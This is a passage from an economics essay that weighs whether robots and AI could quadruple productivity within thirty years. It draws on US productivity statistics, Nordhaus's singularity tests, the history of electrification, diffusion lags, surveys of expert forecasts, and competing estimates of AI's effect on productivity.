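When workers move between industries, the national gain can shrink further. Suppose a town has 20 factory workers who each produce $80 of output an hour and 80 service workers who each produce $40. Robots then let 15 people do the factory's work, and the other five move into services. Output per hour rises by a third in the factory but by only 4 percent in the town. Capello and colleagues, whom Schneider also cites, found no effect of robots on productivity in 260 European regions between 2013 and 2017, which they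 attribute to this kind of movement. In the example, though, the movement reduces the gain without eliminating it, so it can't fully explain their result.

### The puzzle of American factories

US manufacturing uses robots heavily, yet its productivity has barely grown for almost twenty years. The table shows figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics release of 8 December 2026. Each period runs from one business-cycle peak to the next, except the latest, which runs to the third quarter of 2026.

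| Sector and period | Growth in output per hour, percent a year | Multiple in thirty years |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing, 2007–2019 | 0.1 | 1.03 |
| Manufacturing, since 2019 | 0.3 | 1.09 |
| All nonfarm business, 2007–2019 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| All nonfarm business, since 2019 | 2.3 | 2.0 |

Since 2019, factory output has grown by 0.1 percent a year and hours worked have fallen by 0.2 percent a year, so manufacturing productivity has grown by 0.3 percent a year. At that rate, it would take more than 460 years to rise fourfold. Over the past year, manufacturing productivity fell by 0.1 percent.

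Much of the slowdown in manufacturing productivity growth comes from computers and electronics. Atalay, Hortaçsu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Is Manufacturing Productivity Growth So Low?*, found that this industry accounts for nearly all the growth in manufacturing TFP since 1987. Its TFP grew by 7.4 percent a year from 1997 to 2009 but by only 1.2 percent a year from 2009 to 2023. The industry also shrank from 12.3 percent of manufacturing output in 2000 to 5.5 percent in 2023. When it made up a tenth of manufacturing, growth of 7.4 percent added about 0.7 percentage points a year to manufacturing TFP growth. At its current share and growth rate, it adds less than 0.1 points.

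The other manufacturing industries combined had close to zero TFP growth over the whole period from 1987. They include carmaking, the industry that uses the most robots. Robots may have kept productivity from falling, but they were not enough to produce noticeable growth.

Official statistics probably understate manufacturing output. To measure output, statisticians divide the value of sales by a price index. If televisions get better and their price stays the same, the index should fall, because buyers are getting more for their money. If the index misses the improvement, measured output is too low.

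Atalay and colleagues looked for this error by comparing producer-reported prices with those in consumer statistics, which seem to capture more of the quality improvements. DeLong (2025), in *How Has U.S. Manufacturing Been Going Over the Past Generation?*, gives an example from an earlier draft of their paper. Between 1997 and 2023, television prices fell by 15.4 percent a year in the consumer index but by only 3 percent in the producer index. A television that cost $1,000 in 1997 would therefore cost $13 in 2023 according to the consumer index, but about $450 according to the producer index.

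Better components also mean that manufacturers use more inputs than the statistics show, which partly offsets the error. Allowing for both, Atalay and colleagues estimate that official figures understate manufacturing TFP growth by 0.65 percentage points a year. With that correction, manufacturing TFP has grown by roughly half a percent a year since 2009 instead of falling slightly.

The correction does not explain why growth slowed, because the error was slightly larger before 2009 than after. Chad Syverson, who also worked on the new study, likewise judged in Brookings' *The slowdown in manufacturing productivity growth* (2016) that the slowdown was mostly real. Correcting the figures for factory goods would not reveal a national productivity boom either. Other industries buy those goods as equipment, so counting the improvements properly raises the amount of capital they are measured as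 using and lowers their TFP growth. Atalay and colleagues estimate that the official figures overstate TFP growth outside manufacturing by 0.25 percentage points a year.

### How much of recent growth comes from AI?

Annual productivity growth in the wider economy has been 0.8 percentage points higher since 2019 than it was between 2007 and 2019. Factory robots are an unlikely cause, since manufacturing productivity has hardly grown and the sector employs only about a tenth of workers.

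AI is a more plausible cause, but its contribution is unknown. Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, a Reuters report on the December figures, says economists and policymakers expect spending on AI to bring significant productivity gains. That is a forecast, and the Bureau's release does not separate AI from other causes. Even if AI caused all of the extra 0.8 points, this would be only a quarter of the increase needed to get from 1.5 percent to the fourfold pace. AI almost certainly didn't cause all of it, because the period began three years before ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

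In the latest quarter, productivity rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent, the fastest since the third quarter of 2020. Output grew at that rate while hours worked did not change. Mutikani suggests that this could explain why employers added only 63,000 jobs a month despite strong economic growth. AI could produce this pattern by letting firms expand without hiring, but so could a rise in demand, because firms can get more out of their existing staff for a few months.

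### Nordhaus's tests

A break in growth should affect statistics besides productivity. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, a draft of a paper published in 2021, Nordhaus (2017) proposed six tests for such effects. He defines a singularity as the point at which economic growth passes 20 percent a year.

The tests come from a growth model in which machines keep improving quickly while the workforce hardly grows. If the elasticity of substitution between machines and people is above 1, capital's share of income rises, and capital growth adds more and more to output. In Nordhaus's simulation, the elasticity is 1.25 and machines improve by 10 percent a year. Growth stays modest for decades, passes 20 percent a year when capital receives about 80 percent of income, and rises sharply after around 70 years.

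| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found in US data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution above 1 | Close to 1, too uncertain to say which side | Ambiguous |
| Accelerating productivity | TFP growth peaked in the 1950s | Negative |
| Rising capital share | Up by nearly 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | Ratio falling slowly since 1960 | Negative |
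| Information technology a rising share of capital | Rising, but still small | Positive |
| Productivity gains that statistics miss | No broad surge in industries that use computers | Negative |

The last test addresses the argument that official statistics leave out much of what Silicon Valley produces. If computers were improving faster than the statistics show, the industries that use them would have unexplained productivity gains. Nordhaus found no such gains on a broad scale.

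If the trends in the two positive tests continued, a singularity would be about a century away. Nordhaus calculated that capital's share of income would reach 80 percent around 2100, give or take 20 years. Workers now receive 52.7 percent of nonfarm business income, which leaves 47.3 percent for capital and other income. At 0.47 points a year, the rate Nordhaus used, that share would reach 80 percent in about 70 years, close to his original date.

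The tests are more useful for checking whether an acceleration has begun than for forecasting what advanced robots would do. Their dates come from extending a straight line through past data, so they don't account for any acceleration, and Nordhaus's data end around 2015. The capital share can also rise for reasons unrelated to automation, such as higher housing costs.

### Stanford's tracker

Researchers at Stanford now run a similar set of tests every month. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 indicators and rates how strongly each one points to a takeoff, meaning explosive growth driven by AI. These were the ratings in June 2026:

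| Evidence of takeoff | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Information technology as a share of equipment; software relative to research assets; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output, TFP and labour productivity; real interest rates; total energy use; two measures of capital's share along supply chains |

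The Stanford team sees "no decisive evidence of takeoff at present". None of the three indicators that measure growth directly shows a break. Most of the signs of change are in what businesses own, which is consistent with heavy spending on AI that has not yet raised output much.

The supply-chain measures matter most for robots. They show how much of each dollar spent on a product goes to the owners of capital, including those at all the suppliers. Suppose a factory pays 30 cents of each dollar to its workers, keeps 20 cents for its owners and pays 50 cents to suppliers, who divide their income equally between workers and owners. Capital's share is then 20 + 25 = 45 cents. If robots could mine the materials, make the parts and assemble more robots without human help, capital's share would reach the full dollar. In electronics, capital's share has been flat or falling slightly, and the highest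 share in any industry is lower than it was earlier this century.

The tracker leaves out three of Nordhaus's tests. The elasticity of substitution is hard to estimate reliably and keep up to date, and no regular data exist on productivity gains that official statistics miss. The Stanford team rejected the third, the ratio of capital to output, because it could move in either direction. It might rise if machines multiplied before they raised output much, then fall once machines could do most of the work and each unit of capital produced more.

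The two strong ratings are weaker evidence than they sound. The Stanford team checks whether each indicator is now further above its 2010 trend level than ordinary fluctuations would explain. An indicator that has kept rising at its old rate can therefore count as strong evidence. According to the team's notes, this happened with both capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets.

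### Telling a break from ordinary fluctuation

The Stanford team separates real changes from noise by simulating many possible paths for each indicator, based on its behaviour up to 2019. It then compares the indicator's average over the past year with the simulated values. An average above 80 percent of them counts as mild evidence of a real change, and one above 95 percent counts as strong evidence.

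Some indicators will pass these thresholds by chance. If nothing had changed and the 12 indicators moved independently, two or three of them would show at least mild evidence at any given time. Five did in June 2026. Under those assumptions, the chance of five or more would be about 7 percent. The true chance is higher because the indicators are related and some were already rising.

Smaller changes in productivity growth take longer to detect. The table shows how many years of data would give an 80 percent chance of passing the threshold for strong evidence. It assumes that growth in a typical year differs from its long-run average by 1.5 percentage points, roughly in line with post-war experience, and that one year's deviation doesn't help predict the next.

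| Lasting increase in growth | New growth rate, from 2.2 percent | Years of data needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 points, as Graetz and Michaels found for robots | 2.6 percent | 107 |
| 0.5 points | 2.7 percent | 56 |
| 1 point | 3.2 percent | 14 |
| 2.5 points | 4.7 percent | 2 |

Economists could therefore never have determined from national statistics whether industrial robots raised productivity, so they compare industries and firms. If productivity growth jumped to a fourfold rise every thirty years, national statistics would show it much sooner.

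Two years is too optimistic, however, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Productivity growth was 0.7 percentage points below its long-run average over the 2007–2019 cycle, and it reached about 5 percent a year for a while after 1933, partly as a rebound from the Depression. To rule out a rebound, the faster growth would have to last through at least one full business cycle, or around ten years.

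Single quarters and years are much less informative. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated productivity growth in the third quarter of 2026 at 3.6 percent, but soon revised it to 4.9 percent. It also raised its estimate of growth over the previous year from 2.1 percent, reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, to 2.4 percent. Output per hour at nonfinancial corporations rose by 5 percent over the same year, slightly faster than the fourfold pace, but a one-year rise of that size in one part of the economy is well within ordinary fluctuation.

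Even ten years of fast productivity growth would not show that the growth rate had risen permanently, because a one-time gain spread over a decade would look the same. Only growth in the following years would distinguish the two.

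## How long earlier technologies took to raise productivity

American factories first used electric motors to drive machinery in 1883, but their productivity did not surge until the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous in a 1990 article that compared the electric dynamo with the computer. *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) quotes David's figures for 1900. That year, about twenty years after the first power stations, only 3 percent of American homes had electric light, and motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove factory machines.

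The table shows how electrification and productivity developed in American manufacturing. Its motor capacities come from Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment*, and its figures for total power and output per hour from Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983).

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory power, percent | Growth in output per hour over the previous ten years, percent a year |
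|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| 1899 | 5 | 1.4 |
| 1909 | 25 | 1.3 |
| 1919 | 53 | 1.1 |
| 1929 | 78 | 5.6 |

Electric motors already supplied half of the power in 1919, yet productivity growth had been slowing for thirty years. Replacing steam with electricity was not enough to make productivity grow faster.

### Why factories had to change their layout

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned iron shafts that ran the length of each floor below the ceiling. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines, so the machines had to stand in rows alongside the shafts. Everything turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room.

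The first factories to electrify replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts that carried power to the machines. Devine describes a Connecticut textile mill where a single motor drove 1,200 looms. Later, factories divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a shorter shaft. Finally they gave every machine its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive.

The large gains came with unit drive, which gave each machine its own electric motor. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain that factories could place machines in the order of the work, so materials moved through faster. Without heavy shafts overhead, buildings could be lighter and only one storey high. A factory could also rearrange one department without stopping the others.

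Most owners waited because their old plants still worked and replacing them did not pay. Cheap electricity from large regional power stations became widely available only after about 1914, and architects and engineers needed time to learn to design the new factories. Firms then built many new plants during the investment boom of the 1920s. Some older plants still used electrically driven shafts in the 1960s.

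In addition to technology, David and Wright point to the end of mass immigration from Europe as a cause of the surge, because it made labour scarce. After 1920, industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher relative to prices than ten years earlier, so firms had more reason to use workers well.

By the late 1930s, British factories had electrified about as fully as American ones, but their total factor productivity growth had risen only from 0.6 to 1.9 percent a year, while American factories had exceeded 5 percent a year in the 1920s. David and Wright suggest that schooling was one reason for the gap, because American firms could hire many high-school graduates who learned new routines easily, while Britain's apprenticeship system was in decline.

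During the 1920s, electrification helped productivity in American manufacturing grow faster than the pace needed for a fourfold rise in thirty years. Total factor productivity grew by 76 percent in manufacturing that decade, compared with 22 percent in the private economy as a whole. But output per hour in manufacturing rose only 2.4-fold between 1919 and 1948, and the rest of the economy gained less.

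A humanoid robot in a warehouse designed for people is a little like an electric motor turning the old shafts in a factory built for steam power. The firm can adopt the robot without rebuilding anything, which should speed adoption, but it also keeps a layout that suits human workers. Larger gains may not come until firms have buildings designed around robots.

### Computers and Solow's paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". This became known as Solow's paradox, and David offered the history of electrification as an explanation.

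Computers were a smaller part of the economy than they seemed. David and Wright cite estimates that computers provided 0.6 percent of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979, 5 percent in 1985 and 18 percent in 1992. They compare computer use in the late 1980s with factory electrification around 1900. They add that personal computers were general-purpose machines, which firms had to adapt to particular tasks at considerable cost.

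Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn't Technology Sped Up Productivity?* describes about 25 years of slow productivity growth followed by a faster decade from 1995. Growth then slowed again, averaging only 1.5 percent a year between 2007 and 2019. A temporary rise like this adds little to productivity growth over thirty years. For example, an extra 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years would leave productivity 16 percent higher than it would otherwise have been.

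In both cases, productivity rose only after a long delay, but the growth then lasted for different lengths of time. US productivity grew by an average of 2.8 percent a year for fifty years after 1920, whereas the computer boom lasted about ten. David and Wright warned in 1999 against using the dynamo's history to predict the computer's future, because a technology's path depends on later decisions by firms and governments. Their warning also applies to using either technology to predict the effect of robots.

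### Whether adoption has become faster

Studies of many technologies find that new ones now reach countries sooner after their invention. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, examined 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention, with shorter lags for newer technologies. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended this research to 31 technologies, including recent digital and renewable-energy ones. They estimate that the average lag fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented since 2000.

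The fall in lags may be partly an illusion, since a technology invented after 2000 is too new to show a forty-year lag. The recent technologies are also unrepresentative, because many are digital, and people can adopt a new online service with a phone they already own. Robots are more like older technologies such as tractors and lorries, because each additional user needs another machine.

These lags also measure when a technology arrives in a country, which may be long before most firms use it. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) separates the date of arrival from the intensity of use, which is how much of a technology a country uses relative to the size of its economy. Electric motors had arrived in American factories by 1883, for instance, but their intensity of use stayed low for decades.

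Comin and Mestieri found that over two hundred years, the delay before new technologies arrived in poor countries moved closer to the delay in rich ones, but the gap in how intensively they used those technologies widened. On average, non-Western countries used technologies about half as intensively as Western ones. They estimate that differences in arrival delays and intensity of use together explain three-quarters of the growth in the income gap between Western and non-Western countries since 1820. Fink and colleagues find a similar gap in intensity today, though it seems to be closing for technologies invented since 2000.

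How intensively a country uses a technology matters more for national productivity than how soon the technology first arrives. If every country had a few robot warehouses by 2030, the adoption lag for robots would be very short, but they would have almost no effect on output per hour.

### The productivity J-curve

A new technology can lower measured productivity before raising it. Firms have to train workers, redesign processes and try things that fail. National statistics count the hours people spend on this work but mostly leave out the value of what they create, such as a better way to run a warehouse. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then rises above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

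Suppose a warehouse has 100 workers and handles $10 million of business a year. Ten of them spend a year planning a new layout for robots, and the other 90 handle $9 million. Total hours haven't changed, so measured productivity falls by 10 percent. If statisticians counted the new layout as an investment worth $1 million, they would record no fall. The next year all 100 workers are back at their usual jobs, and the new layout lets them handle $11 million. Measured productivity rises by 22 percent, but it is only 10 percent higher than before the planning began.

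The dip in this example exists only in the statistics, but evidence from American manufacturers suggests that much of the dip with AI is a real fall in productivity. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combined Census Bureau surveys with performance data on tens of thousands of businesses. The AI studied included machine vision and systems that predict when equipment needs maintenance. Plants that used more AI had lower productivity at first, even though they had chosen to adopt it. They also held more unfinished goods, bought more industrial robots and employed fewer workers, which suggests that they were changing their production methods.

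The size of the loss is very uncertain. McElheran and colleagues measured AI use on an index and compared plants one standard deviation apart, a typical difference between plants. When they controlled for management, computing and other characteristics, plants that used more AI had 1.3 percent lower total factor productivity (TFP). When they followed the same businesses from 2012 to 2017, they found a loss of about 2 percent.

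Their third method gave a loss of 44 percent. Its instrumental variable was managers' answers about whether a lack of AI expertise was a barrier, and it assumed that these answers affected productivity only through AI use. The result applies to the plants, about 3 percent of the sample, that adopted AI because their managers saw no shortage of expertise. Those managers may have underestimated the difficulty, in which case poor judgement could explain both the adoption and some of the losses. The smaller estimates are therefore a better guide to the typical plant.

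The losses were much larger at plants at least 25 years old. McElheran and colleagues attribute roughly half the loss at these plants to the plants dropping useful management practices, such as reviewing performance figures with front-line workers. This suggests, as did electrification in the 1920s, that new technology works best in new plants. McElheran told MIT Sloan that "AI isn't plug-and-play" and that the changes it requires are hardest for established firms.

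Firms that used AI in 2017 and survived until 2021 grew faster than others. Among younger plants, a typical difference in AI use was associated with productivity growth about 2 percentage points higher over the four years, or half a point a year. That is a fifth of the increase needed to go from 2.2 percent a year to a fourfold rise every thirty years. This estimate overstates the average gain because it leaves out firms that closed.

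These results come from early users. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that 22.8 percent of manufacturing plants used any AI in 2021, and most of those used little. In the earlier study, 43 percent of plant managers named cost as a barrier and 28 percent had trouble finding a use for AI. The surveys also predate ChatGPT, so they provide little evidence about AI that can take instructions like an employee.

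### What a delay does to the thirty-year total

If productivity grows by 2.2 percent a year during a delay of d years, the growth rate needed afterwards to reach a fourfold rise by year 30 is

required growth = (4 ÷ 1.022^d)^(1 ÷ (30 − d)) − 1

| Years at 2.2 percent | Growth needed afterwards, percent a year | Thirty-year multiple if growth then rises only to 4.7 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 | 4 |
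| 10 | 6.0 | 3.1 |
| 15 | 7.3 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 10 | 2.5 |

Fink and colleagues found an average lag of fifteen years for recent technologies. If robots and embodied AI took that long to raise productivity growth, productivity would have to grow by 7.3 percent a year over the next fifteen years to quadruple in thirty. Productivity in American manufacturing did not grow that fast even during its surge in the 1920s. That surge began 36 years after factories first used electric motors, a delay longer than the whole thirty-year period.

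Delay matters much less if the growth that follows is explosive. Productivity could grow at its ordinary rate for almost 27 years and still quadruple by year 30 if it then grew 30 percent a year. With later growth of 15 percent a year, the slow period could last nearly 24 years. A long diffusion lag is therefore strong evidence against a fourfold rise only if robots would speed up growth moderately.

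### Whether equipment and skills could change fast enough

The economist Benjamin Jones, who helped develop the 2019 weak-link model, doubts that growth of 30 percent a year is possible for long. At that rate productivity would double about every two and a half years, and he thinks each doubling would almost certainly require new kinds of equipment. The change from horses to aeroplanes took generations. It required airports, suppliers and pilots, and made stables and coach drivers largely unnecessary. Growth of 30 percent a year would require even bigger changes, one after another, within a few decades. People who owned the old equipment or had the old skills would try to stop these changes.

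Skills may be harder to replace than machines. If productivity grew 30 percent a year, it would double about 15 times during a forty-year career, compared with fewer than three times if it rose fourfold every thirty years. East Asia has come close to the fourfold pace since 1990, so the difficulty of replacing skills is a much stronger objection to 30 percent growth than to a fourfold rise. Benjamin Jones accepts that 30 percent growth is more plausible if it lasts only about a decade.

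Davidson replies that if everyone in the world consumed as much as people who now spend $1 million a year, average consumption would rise about 100-fold without new kinds of goods. Benjamin Jones answers that this is mostly catch-up growth, and that poor countries often fail to use existing technology because of corruption, conflict or weak property rights, problems that AI would not obviously fix.

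The objection about equipment is weaker if robots add to the economy instead of transforming what already exists. An economy that doubles its capital by building copies of its factories has half its capital in new plants, even if it scraps none of the old ones. Robots staff the new plants, so output can rise without anyone retraining. Binder's calculations describe this kind of growth. But it still requires land, permits and a lot of construction, and old plants would have to close if the new ones took their customers.

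### Which parts of Binder's reply apply to robots

Binder argues that slow diffusion can only delay an explosion. He says nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and he calls a few years of diffusion "a rounding error" compared with that uncertainty. He also expects AI workers, particularly software, to spread more like skilled labourers joining the economy than like cars or trains. He notes that firms and individuals have taken up generative AI faster than they did the personal computer or the internet.

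His general point is sound if robots can eventually do nearly all work and build more robots, because a late start does not stop growth from compounding. The precedents do not establish that this will happen, since neither electric motors nor computers could reproduce themselves, and the productivity surges they produced ended. The lag also matters over a fixed period. If human-level AI arrived in 2050, only six of the next thirty years would remain, and a five-year lag would take up most of them.

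The comparison with new employees works well for software. A firm can give an AI system instructions in ordinary language, let it use the same programs as the staff and run a thousand copies the next day. Firms may still need to reorganise to get the full benefit, as the manufacturers did, but they don't have to wait for robots to be built.

The comparison only partly fits robots. A humanoid that could use ordinary tools and learn a job by watching someone might fit into an existing workplace much as a new employee does. That would avoid some of the kind of delay that came from redesigning factories for electric motors. But most of the work that today's robots can do is still in spaces built for them.

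Even if robots are easy to adopt, making them takes time. Suppose factories make 100,000 capable robots in the first year. If production doubles every year, they will have made 100 million after about ten years. If it doubles every two years, that takes 17 years, and if it doubles every six years, as the world's stock of robots has recently done, it takes about 42. These figures ignore robots that wear out. The delay therefore depends mainly on how fast the robot industry can grow, and software that can be distributed quickly shortens it only if it helps factories make robots faster.

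Certification is another cost that software workers mostly avoid. A robot strong enough to lift a patient can injure one, so its makers have to show it is safe around people. They can spread the cost of approving one model over many copies, but a robot that is safe in a fenced-off warehouse may need new tests for a hospital or a building site.

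## What economists and AI researchers forecast, and how past forecasts fared

Economists mostly expect even very capable AI to speed up growth only moderately, and the reason they give most often is that it will spread slowly. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed economists, AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average to complete.

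### Growth if AI and robots advance quickly

Respondents forecast US growth overall and under three scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes. In the moderate scenario, robots can do the dishes as fast as people, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory in the world. AI counts as able to do a task only if it does the task as cheaply and reliably as people do today, so the rapid scenario removes the high costs that now keep robots out of most work.

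On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance, superforecasters 13 percent and the public 18 percent. The table shows each group's median forecasts for annual GDP growth in 2045–2049.

| Group | People who answered | Growth overall, percent | Growth after rapid AI progress, percent | Typical range after rapid progress, percent | Thirty-year multiple after rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
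| Economists | 64 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.0–7.0 | 2.7 |
| Superforecasters | 35 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 1.0–7.0 | 3.1 |
| Public | 261 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 2.5–7.1 | 3.3 |
| AI experts | 47 | 3.0 | 5.3 | 2.3–9.3 | 3.9 |

The typical respondent saw a 10 percent chance of growth below the range and the same chance of growth above it. The multiples are also based on each group's forecast for 2025–2029, and on the assumption that growth changes steadily between the two periods and then stays at the later rate.

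These forecasts are for total output, but productivity would probably grow about as fast. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expects the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62 to 55 percent by 2050, a decline of about half a percent a year. If the adult population grew by half a percent a year, total hours would barely change.

The economists' TFP forecasts are consistent with this. Their median forecast for TFP growth in the late 2040s is 1.5 percent a year overall and 2.5 percent if AI progresses rapidly. If capital earns a third of income and grows in step with output, productivity grows one and a half times as fast as TFP. TFP growth of 2.5 percent a year then means productivity growth of about 3.75 percent a year, or a threefold rise in thirty years.

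Slow diffusion explains the economists' forecasts for 2030 better than their forecasts for the late 2040s. By the late 2040s, cheap and reliable robots would have existed for at least fifteen years, the average time that recent technologies have taken to reach new countries. The later forecasts may partly reflect the economists' expectation that people will still do a lot of the work. In the rapid scenario, they expect skilled trades and industrial jobs to fall from 13 to 8 percent of the labour force by 2050, and care and service jobs, where productivity might rise slowly, to grow from 46 to 57 percent. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population, trade wars and social unrest.

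Karger and colleagues also found that most of the disagreement in long-run forecasts was about how AI would affect growth, since experts who assumed the same AI abilities still gave very different growth rates. Tom Cunningham, who collects growth predictions in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), had argued that experts disagreed mainly about how capable AI would become. Going by the survey's medians, an economist who became certain of rapid AI progress would raise their growth forecast by only one percentage point, from 2.5 to 3.5 percent.

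The sample is small and may not be typical. About 3 percent of the experts invited completed the survey, and the final sample included only two of the well-known economists the researchers had tried to recruit. The survey also ended before most of the AI advances of 2026. Those advances matter more for the probabilities respondents gave to each scenario than for their forecasts of what would follow from it.

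Two less detailed surveys also suggest moderate expectations. In an October 2026 *Financial Times* survey of 94 economists, 54 percent expected AI to bring significant growth and productivity gains to many or nearly all G20 economies within ten years (reported in 冷眸, 2026, *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美*). The survey gave no growth rate. When Korinek and colleagues asked American adults what they expect of AI, the median answers fit a scenario in which AI adds 8 percent to GDP by 2030.

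### Other growth forecasts from 2025 and 2026

Individual forecasts vary far more than the survey medians. The lowest come from economists who estimate the effects of AI task by task. Karger and colleagues cite the Penn Wharton Budget Model's projection that AI will raise productivity and GDP by a total of 1.5 percent by 2035. They also cite an OECD estimate that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth for ten years in the countries most exposed to it.

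The economist Gad Levanon expects average GDP growth of 3 to 4 percent through 2031 if there is no recession, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026). RAND, an American research institute, simulated the economy from 2025 to 2045 and found that embracing AI agents could raise growth by 3.8 percentage points, though RAND presents this as a scenario, not a prediction.

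The highest forecasts come mainly from people who work on AI. Moll and Imas cite two of them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI could push growth to 10 to 15 percent a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner suggests in an essay that it could be 30 percent or more in the coming decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to plan for the economy to double in a year during the 2030s.

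The table adds the Penn Wharton, OECD and RAND estimates to ordinary growth of 2.2 percent a year.

| Forecast | Measure | Growth, percent a year | Multiple if that rate lasted thirty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Wharton, to 2035 | Output per hour and GDP | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| OECD, ten years | Output per hour | 2.6–3.5 | 2.2–2.8 |
| Levanon, to 2031 | GDP | 3–4 | 2.4–3.2 |
| Moll and Imas, baseline for 10–15 years | GDP | 4–5 | 3.2–4.3 |
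| RAND, AI agents embraced | GDP | 6 | 5.7 |
| Amodei | GDP | 10–15 | 17–66 |
| Aschenbrenner | GDP | 30 | 2,600 |
| Douglas, 2030s | GDP | 100 | 1 billion |

Productivity would grow more slowly than the forecast GDP if total hours worked rose. None of the forecasters predicts that these rates will last thirty years, so the thirty-year multiples are only a way to compare the forecasts.

Most of the high figures are for what "could" happen and come without a probability. In a typical example, EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the $44 trillion figure for singularity-like conditions. Reaching it from about $32 trillion in 2026 would take growth of roughly 8 percent a year, including any inflation. The article also cites a Forecasting Research Institute finding that about 80 percent of each group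 it asked expected the world at the end of 2030 to look much like 2026.

Moll and Imas suggest that AI insiders may be extrapolating from their immediate surroundings, where change is very fast, to the rest of the economy, and they also mention motivated reasoning. They say their own range of 4 to 5 percent is not a forecast, because the uncertainty is enormous. Their bet against 15 percent growth is more informative. The bet measures growth in output per person from its previous peak, so a rebound from a recession would not count. The economist Arnold Kling reads the odds as four to one against such growth. At those odds, both sides break even on average if the chance of 15 percent growth by the end of 2033 is 20 percent.

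Few of these forecasts cover robots in much detail. Seba and colleagues' prediction of 100 percent growth by the late 2030s is explicitly about humanoids, while Korinek and colleagues reach 15 percent growth in 2030 from cognitive work alone. The survey's rapid scenario is unusual because it specifies what robots can do, and several groups then forecast growth under it.

### Why two estimates from 2024 differ tenfold

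In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add only 0.07 percentage points a year to American TFP growth over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied with an estimate of 0.68 points, using the same formula:

TFP gain = share of GDP in tasks AI can affect × share of those tasks worth automating × average cost saving × labour's share of value

If a task accounts for 10 percent of an economy's costs and AI makes it 30 percent cheaper, the economy saves 3 percent of its costs and can use the freed resources to produce more. The formula adds up these savings across tasks. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the formula's inputs.

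| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks AI can affect | 20 percent | 60 percent |
| Share of those tasks worth automating | 23 percent | 50 percent |
| Average cost saving | 27 percent | 40 percent |
| Labour's share of value | 53.5 percent | 57 percent |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66 percent | 6.8 percent |

Aghion and Bunel's result is about ten times as large as Acemoglu's because their first three inputs are 3, 2.2 and 1.5 times as large as his, and these differences multiply.

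Investment would add to the gains. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* reports Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise GDP by 0.93 to 1.16 percent over ten years, or by up to 1.56 percent with an investment boom. By the earlier rule that productivity grows one and a half times as fast as TFP, Aghion and Bunel's estimate would add about one percentage point to annual productivity growth, bringing it to about 3.2 percent, still well short of the fourfold pace. Aghion and Bunel also expect the boost to be temporary unless AI automates the production of new ideas.

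Both estimates use evidence about AI from around the time of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. AI has since become much better at long tasks. According to *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude led more than 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. The 2024 inputs also leave out robots that could do new kinds of physical work, and the formula has no term for AI that speeds up research.

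*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) updates the estimate with experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks. Each year of progress in AI models cut task time by 8 percent. Projecting this forward gives an average productivity gain of 175 percent on affected tasks, and a gain of 20 percent for the whole economy over ten years.

That result is too high by Acemoglu's definitions. The calculation applies the productivity gain to all the tasks that AI can affect, including those not worth automating. It also uses the productivity gain where his formula uses the cost saving. Someone who becomes 175 percent more productive takes 64 percent less time to do the same work, which is the labour saving. With that saving and Acemoglu's estimate that 23 percent of the affected tasks are worth automating, the ten-year gain is about 1.7 percent. This is two and a half times his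 estimate of the gain but still small.

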